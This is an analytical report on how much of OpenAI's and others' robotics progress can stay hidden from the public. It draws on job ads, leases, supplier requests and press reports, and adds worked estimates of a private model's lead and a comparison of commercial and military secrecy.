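OpenAI's return to robotics left most of these signs, and outsiders pieced much of it together before the company described it.

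| Date | What became known | How |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI is hiring roboticists and wants a trademark that covers humanoids | Its job ads and its trademark application |
| By September 2025 | It has recruited researchers with humanoid experience | *Wired*, from job ads and named hires |
| October 2025 | It has "work in AI robotics and devices" | Its letter to the White House science office |
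| 15 January 2026 | It wants American suppliers of motors and gearboxes | Its own announcement |
| By 23 January 2026 | A robot laboratory has been running since February 2025 | *Business Insider*, from insiders |
| March 2026 | It has leased a large industrial building in Richmond, California | A county property record |
| 19 September 2026 | It has 27 robotics jobs open, up from 11 in May | Its careers page |

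The trademark application became public faster than the other signs. OpenAI filed it on Friday 31 January 2025, and TechCrunch reported it the following Monday, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for Hardware, Robots and AI Chips*. It covered "user-programmable humanoid robots", but a company can apply for a trademark on something it only intends to sell. The job ads were stronger evidence because they described work under way. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*, which summarises the *Wired* report, describes plans to train robots through teleoperation and simulation. Urwin's *OpenAI Appears to Be Entering Its Robotics Era* (2025) lists openings for engineers to design touch sensors and robot limbs, and notes that OpenAI had made no official announcement.

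The laboratory itself took longer to become public. Grandview Independent's *OpenAI signs lease at Richmond’s Portside Commerce Center* cites a *Business Insider* report that about 100 people were working in three shifts around the clock, using hand-held controllers to teach robot arms household tasks. TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not commented publicly on the laboratory's existence or size. An insider described the company's hardware projects as early work outside its core mission.

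OpenAI had made its interest in robots public, though. OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office in October that it would seek manufacturing partners to advance its robotics work. OpenAI's *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026) then invited companies to supply robot parts. OpenAI's job ad *Operations Manager, Data Acquisition* refers to robotic stations and "a large managed workforce".

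How far public knowledge lags behind private robotics work depends on what is hidden. Outsiders could tell that OpenAI had a robotics programme from about the time it began, but they learned of its laboratory roughly 11 months after it opened. Press accounts describe the robots' chores, such as putting bread in a toaster, but give no success rates, so the public still doesn't know how well the robots performed.

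The reported headcount allows a rough estimate of how much data the laboratory collected. If 100 people each recorded five usable hours a day, five days a week, they would produce 2,500 hours a week, and in four weeks they would match the 10,000 hours used to train π0. But accounts of the headcount conflict. Two early accounts describe the laboratory growing fourfold to about 100 contractors, while a later Chinese-language article, TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*, describes it growing from about 100 to more than four times as many. The earlier version is more likely because two outlets agree on it and it was written within weeks of the original report. Still, a data estimate based on second-hand reports could be off by a factor of four.

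### What the lease and the job ads reveal

OpenAI told employees in December 2025 that it planned a second laboratory, in Richmond, California, and *Business Insider* reported the plan in January, before the county recorded the lease on 9 March. The property press had reported the lease by 27 March. *OpenAI's Bay Area leasing streak nabs Richmond industrial deal* (Malone Méndez, 2026) cites the *Mercury News* and county filings. *OpenAI inks deal for potential robotics hub in California's Bay Area* (CoStar News, 2026) suggested that the building could be used to make robots.

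OpenAI did not confirm this. The city's mayor told Richmondside that the site would run day and night and bring 730 jobs, but didn't know how many would be new. The port director understood that OpenAI would develop and test hardware and software there. SFist's *OpenAI to Expand to East Bay* (2026) reports that the building has more than 14,000 amps of electrical capacity, compared with 200 to 4,000 in a typical industrial building. At 480 volts, a common industrial supply, that is over 11 megawatts. This capacity is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans, however, because the developer fitted out the building for a battery company that went bankrupt.

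The job ads support different readings too. Guy Hoffman, a Cornell engineering professor, read all 27 and told *Business Insider* that OpenAI was assembling a team to design custom robots. Mentions of batteries and laser rangefinders hinted at a cable-free mobile robot, according to TMTPost, but Hoffman couldn't tell whether it would have wheels or legs. 小波 (2026), in *OpenAI 重新造机器人*, reads an ad for a supply-chain manager as preparation for mass production. TMTPost argues that OpenAI mainly wants robots to collect data for its own models, and notes that the ads give no production target. The ads are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted to build, but they give little indication of how far it had got.

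OpenAI's schedule suggests that large-scale production with new American suppliers is some way off. In its *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026), OpenAI sought makers of actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints), precision bearings, gears and magnets. It set deadlines of March 2027 for choosing suppliers and April 2027 for starting joint planning, though it expected some partnerships to begin sooner. It could also buy parts abroad in the meantime. Rivals who read the document would learn, more than a year before those deadlines, which parts OpenAI considered important.

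Staff departures can indirectly lead a company to disclose information. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI had handled the agreement and revealed nothing about what its robots could do. But press reports called Kalinowski the head of robotics, and OpenAI, which had not commented on its laboratory at all two months earlier, issued a correction. Its statement, printed in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), named Aditya Ramesh as the head of a Robotics Division with separate engineering and hardware roles.

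A company's absence from an event can also hint at internal changes. At a robotics conference in November, Shao found OpenAI's reserved booth empty, and a Carnegie Mellon roboticist had already heard about the reorganisation. But a rival that judged OpenAI's ambitions by the size of its robotics team would have been wrong, because the company had only moved the work to other teams.

### Why a large lead is possible

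Developers always have their newest models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It used GPT-6 Astra internally for weeks before the launch. A gap of a few months can hide a large gain in robotic skill if the gain comes in a single generation, as the last one did. GPT-5.5 scored under 1 percent on RoboDojo, and Astra scored 22 percent. It is speculation whether a laboratory already has a model with another gain of that size, but the Astra case shows that this could happen without a robotics programme large enough to attract attention.

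Direct control also removes the need to collect teleoperated recordings, the stage that exposed OpenAI's laboratory. Training a policy on such recordings requires hundreds of operators, some of whom will talk about the work. With direct control, a few engineers in one room can connect a general-purpose model to a robot arm. They can run most of the trials in simulation, where they look like any other computing job.

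Even specialists may not expect the next advance. According to 虎嗅, one person in the industry said companies had prepared for a contest between vision-language-action models and world models, and few had expected a general-purpose language model to overtake both. Specialists also disagree about a model they can all test. In an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh, about a third said robotics research was over, while a larger group regarded the new models as tools. They would presumably disagree more about a model they hadn't seen.

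Faster research makes secrecy more valuable. If AI tools double the speed of progress, six months without disclosure hides as much as a year did before. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, predicts that GPT-7 could solve the main problems of embodied AI in 2027. This is a guess, and Wang sells robots and would benefit from better software. If Wang is right, the most important months would be those between the end of the model's training and its release.

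A developer can also use a hidden model on machines the public already knows about. A warehouse company with thousands of ordinary robot arms could install a much better policy overnight. The building and the arms would look the same to neighbours, suppliers and anyone viewing satellite images, and the law would not normally require the company to announce the change.

### Why the lead may be short or hard to use

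Rivals are working on the same problems with similar methods. Within weeks of Astra's launch, models from Anthropic and Google showed the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses in controlling robots. Suppose four rivals each have a 10 percent chance per month of reaching a given capability. The chance that none of them reaches it within six months is 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent, compared with 53 percent if there were only one rival. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, and the chances aren't independent, because rivals read the same papers and hire one another's staff.

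Competition does less to inform the public than to erode each laboratory's lead over its rivals. If three laboratories reach the same capability and none of them announces it, none is ahead of the others, but the public is as far behind as before. Competition leads to disclosure only when one of them wants to attract customers more than it wants to keep the secret. A company with heavy losses to cover usually reaches that point soon.

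A model's skills also don't stay hidden for long after its release. According to 虎嗅, RoboCurve's first results with Astra on a real robot came on 4 September, the day after the launch. The better-known painting video came about a week later. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, tested the model on the first day it was available. Astra's robot skill became public almost immediately, even if few people noticed. Any lead that stays hidden for long must therefore arise before a model's release or in a model that the developer never releases.

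Private tests don't establish that a robot is reliable, because the effects of wear and rough treatment by customers appear only after long use of real machines. Jia Peng, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, told a September conference that Astra was not yet productive and would need another three to five years to become so. A developer that avoids outside customers to keep a robot secret also loses field experience that would help it improve the robot.

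Reliance on suppliers makes robotic development harder to hide and can slow it down. A maker of precision gears may serve several robot companies, so it will notice a large order and may be unable to fill it quickly. OpenAI's plans depend on such parts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman wants robots to build data centres, and eventually to run chip factories and make solar panels. Asked about shortages of parts, Altman replied that robots could make more of them and that this would solve the problem "over a long period of time". Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that Altman describes the robot's "brain" as harder to create than its body. That may be right for a prototype, but a shortage of gears could still delay production in large numbers.

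### A model held back for six months

A worked example shows how much these arguments matter. It needs a definition of capability that can double. One choice is *run length*, the number of steps in a row that a robot has an even chance of completing without a failure. The example rests on four assumptions:

1. The best public model has a run length of 20 steps, so it finishes a 20-step job half the time.
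2. Run length doubles every four months, both inside the developer's laboratory and outside.
3. The developer holds each model back for six months, and no rival matches it in that time.
4. Each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

If a developer holds a model for *h* months and capability doubles every *d* months, its private model is ahead of the public one by a factor of

2^(h/d)

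With *h* = 6 and *d* = 4, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the private model has a run length of about 57 steps. The table gives results for other doubling times.

| Doubling time | Private model's lead | Success on a 20-step job (public model: 50%) | Success on a 100-step job (public model: 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 times | 84% | 42% |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 78% | 29% |
| 6 months | 2.0 times | 71% | 18% |
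| 12 months | 1.4 times | 61% | 9% |

A private model's lead over public models looks modest on a short job but very large on a long one, so an outsider who saw only a short demonstration might miss most of it.

Nobody has established a doubling time for robot skill, but the two XDOF scores give a rough check. Success on the same 16 tasks rose from 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. If steps succeed or fail independently, the number of steps a robot can complete at a given success rate grew by a factor of about 1.8 (the ratio of the logarithms of the two scores). The releases were less than three months apart, which implies a doubling time of roughly three months. Two scores can't establish a trend, however, and the gain may have come from fixing a few specific weaknesses, which the developer can't repeat.

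A lead of 2.8 times would still leave the private model far from factory standards. To finish a 20-step job 99.9 percent of the time, a robot needs a run length of almost 14,000 steps. Getting there from the public model's 20 steps takes about 9.4 doublings, or a little over three years at the assumed pace, and holding a model for six months puts the developer only one and a half doublings ahead. In this example, the private model is much better than anything the public has seen but still too unreliable for most unsupervised work.

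### When a factory has to be built

Accounting for hardware changes the result and requires two more assumptions: buying and connecting existing robots takes three months, and building a new robot factory takes 24 months. Both periods start when the private model is ready, and the public gets the model six months after that.

| Where the robots come from | Robots ready | Time the developer has them working before the model is public |
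|---|---|---|
| The developer already owns them | Month 0 | 6 months |
| It buys them from another company | Month 3 | 3 months |
| It starts a factory when the model is ready | Month 24 | None |
| It started a factory two years earlier | Month 0 | 6 months |

In the third case, the company loses its software lead long before its first robot leaves the factory. By then, any company that already had suitable robots could have been using the released model for 18 months. A robot maker such as Unitree might benefit more from the model than the company that trained it.

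Starting first could still give the developer a lead in production. If rivals start building factories only when the model becomes public, their factories would open six months after the developer's. At 1,000 robots a month, the developer would then be 6,000 robots ahead. The lead would be visible, though, because a factory under construction for two years is hard to hide.

The fourth case is the most plausible way for a company to gain a large hidden lead. The company openly builds ordinary-looking production capacity before its software is good enough to justify the expense, and keeps only the software secret. Outsiders would know about the factory but might dismiss it as a bad investment. OpenAI's lease and supplier search fit this strategy, but they fit a data-collection site or a product it hasn't finished designing equally well. The strategy is risky because, if the software comes late,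 the company has paid for a factory full of robots that can't do much.

Holding the model for longer could increase the lead. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives a 64-fold lead at 24 months. But this assumes that every competitor stays six doublings behind for two years, and Astra's rivals showed comparable robot skill within weeks.

### Companies and armed forces compared

The following estimates are inferences from the cases and calculations above, and concern how far reality could run ahead of public knowledge.

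| What is hidden | Commercial developer | Military developer |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Commonly several months, possibly a year or more | Possibly several years for narrow systems |
| Prototype | About a year, longer for a small team | Several years |
| Fleet | Weeks or months for its existence, indefinitely for its success rate | Years for dozens of machines at a remote base, much less for thousands in use |

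Among companies, hidden progress in software deserves the most concern. Delays of several months between training and release are documented, and the only inference is that an unreleased model might be much better with robots. A company could keep a lead for longer if it stopped selling its best models and used them itself. It would lose revenue, but it might accept the loss if the models were more valuable for its own research or factories.

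A prototype needs more people and a place to work. OpenAI's laboratory stayed out of the press for most of a year, and no one has shown that it took unusual precautions. A smaller team that bought standard arms and advertised no specialised jobs could probably stay hidden longer. But it would have trouble building its own joints and hands without suppliers or recruiters learning something about the design.

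Armed forces are best able to hide prototypes because they have guarded land and can punish leaks. The two American fighter demonstrators stayed secret for up to about three years. Armed forces are in a weaker position on general-purpose software, because the most capable models come from companies that compete for staff with salaries of up to $500,000, the top of the range in OpenAI's robotics ads. A military that wants the best model usually has to buy access to it, as the Pentagon did in the agreement that led Kalinowski to resign.

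A secret military system is therefore more likely to combine a known model with hidden equipment, data and connecting software. Changes to the harness alone nearly doubled Astra's success rate on RoboDojo. An army could classify similar changes and gain a real advantage while using the same model as everyone else. Jamming would still cut a vehicle off from the largest models during a battle.

Large fleets are the hardest to hide. An army might keep 50 autonomous vehicles hidden on a closed range for years, much as the US Air Force hid its stealth aircraft in the Nevada desert. But if it used 5,000 in a war, the enemy would film them and recover the wrecks. Even then, the army could keep secret how many were driving themselves, because a wreck may contain an autonomy computer without showing whether a person was steering when the vehicle was hit.
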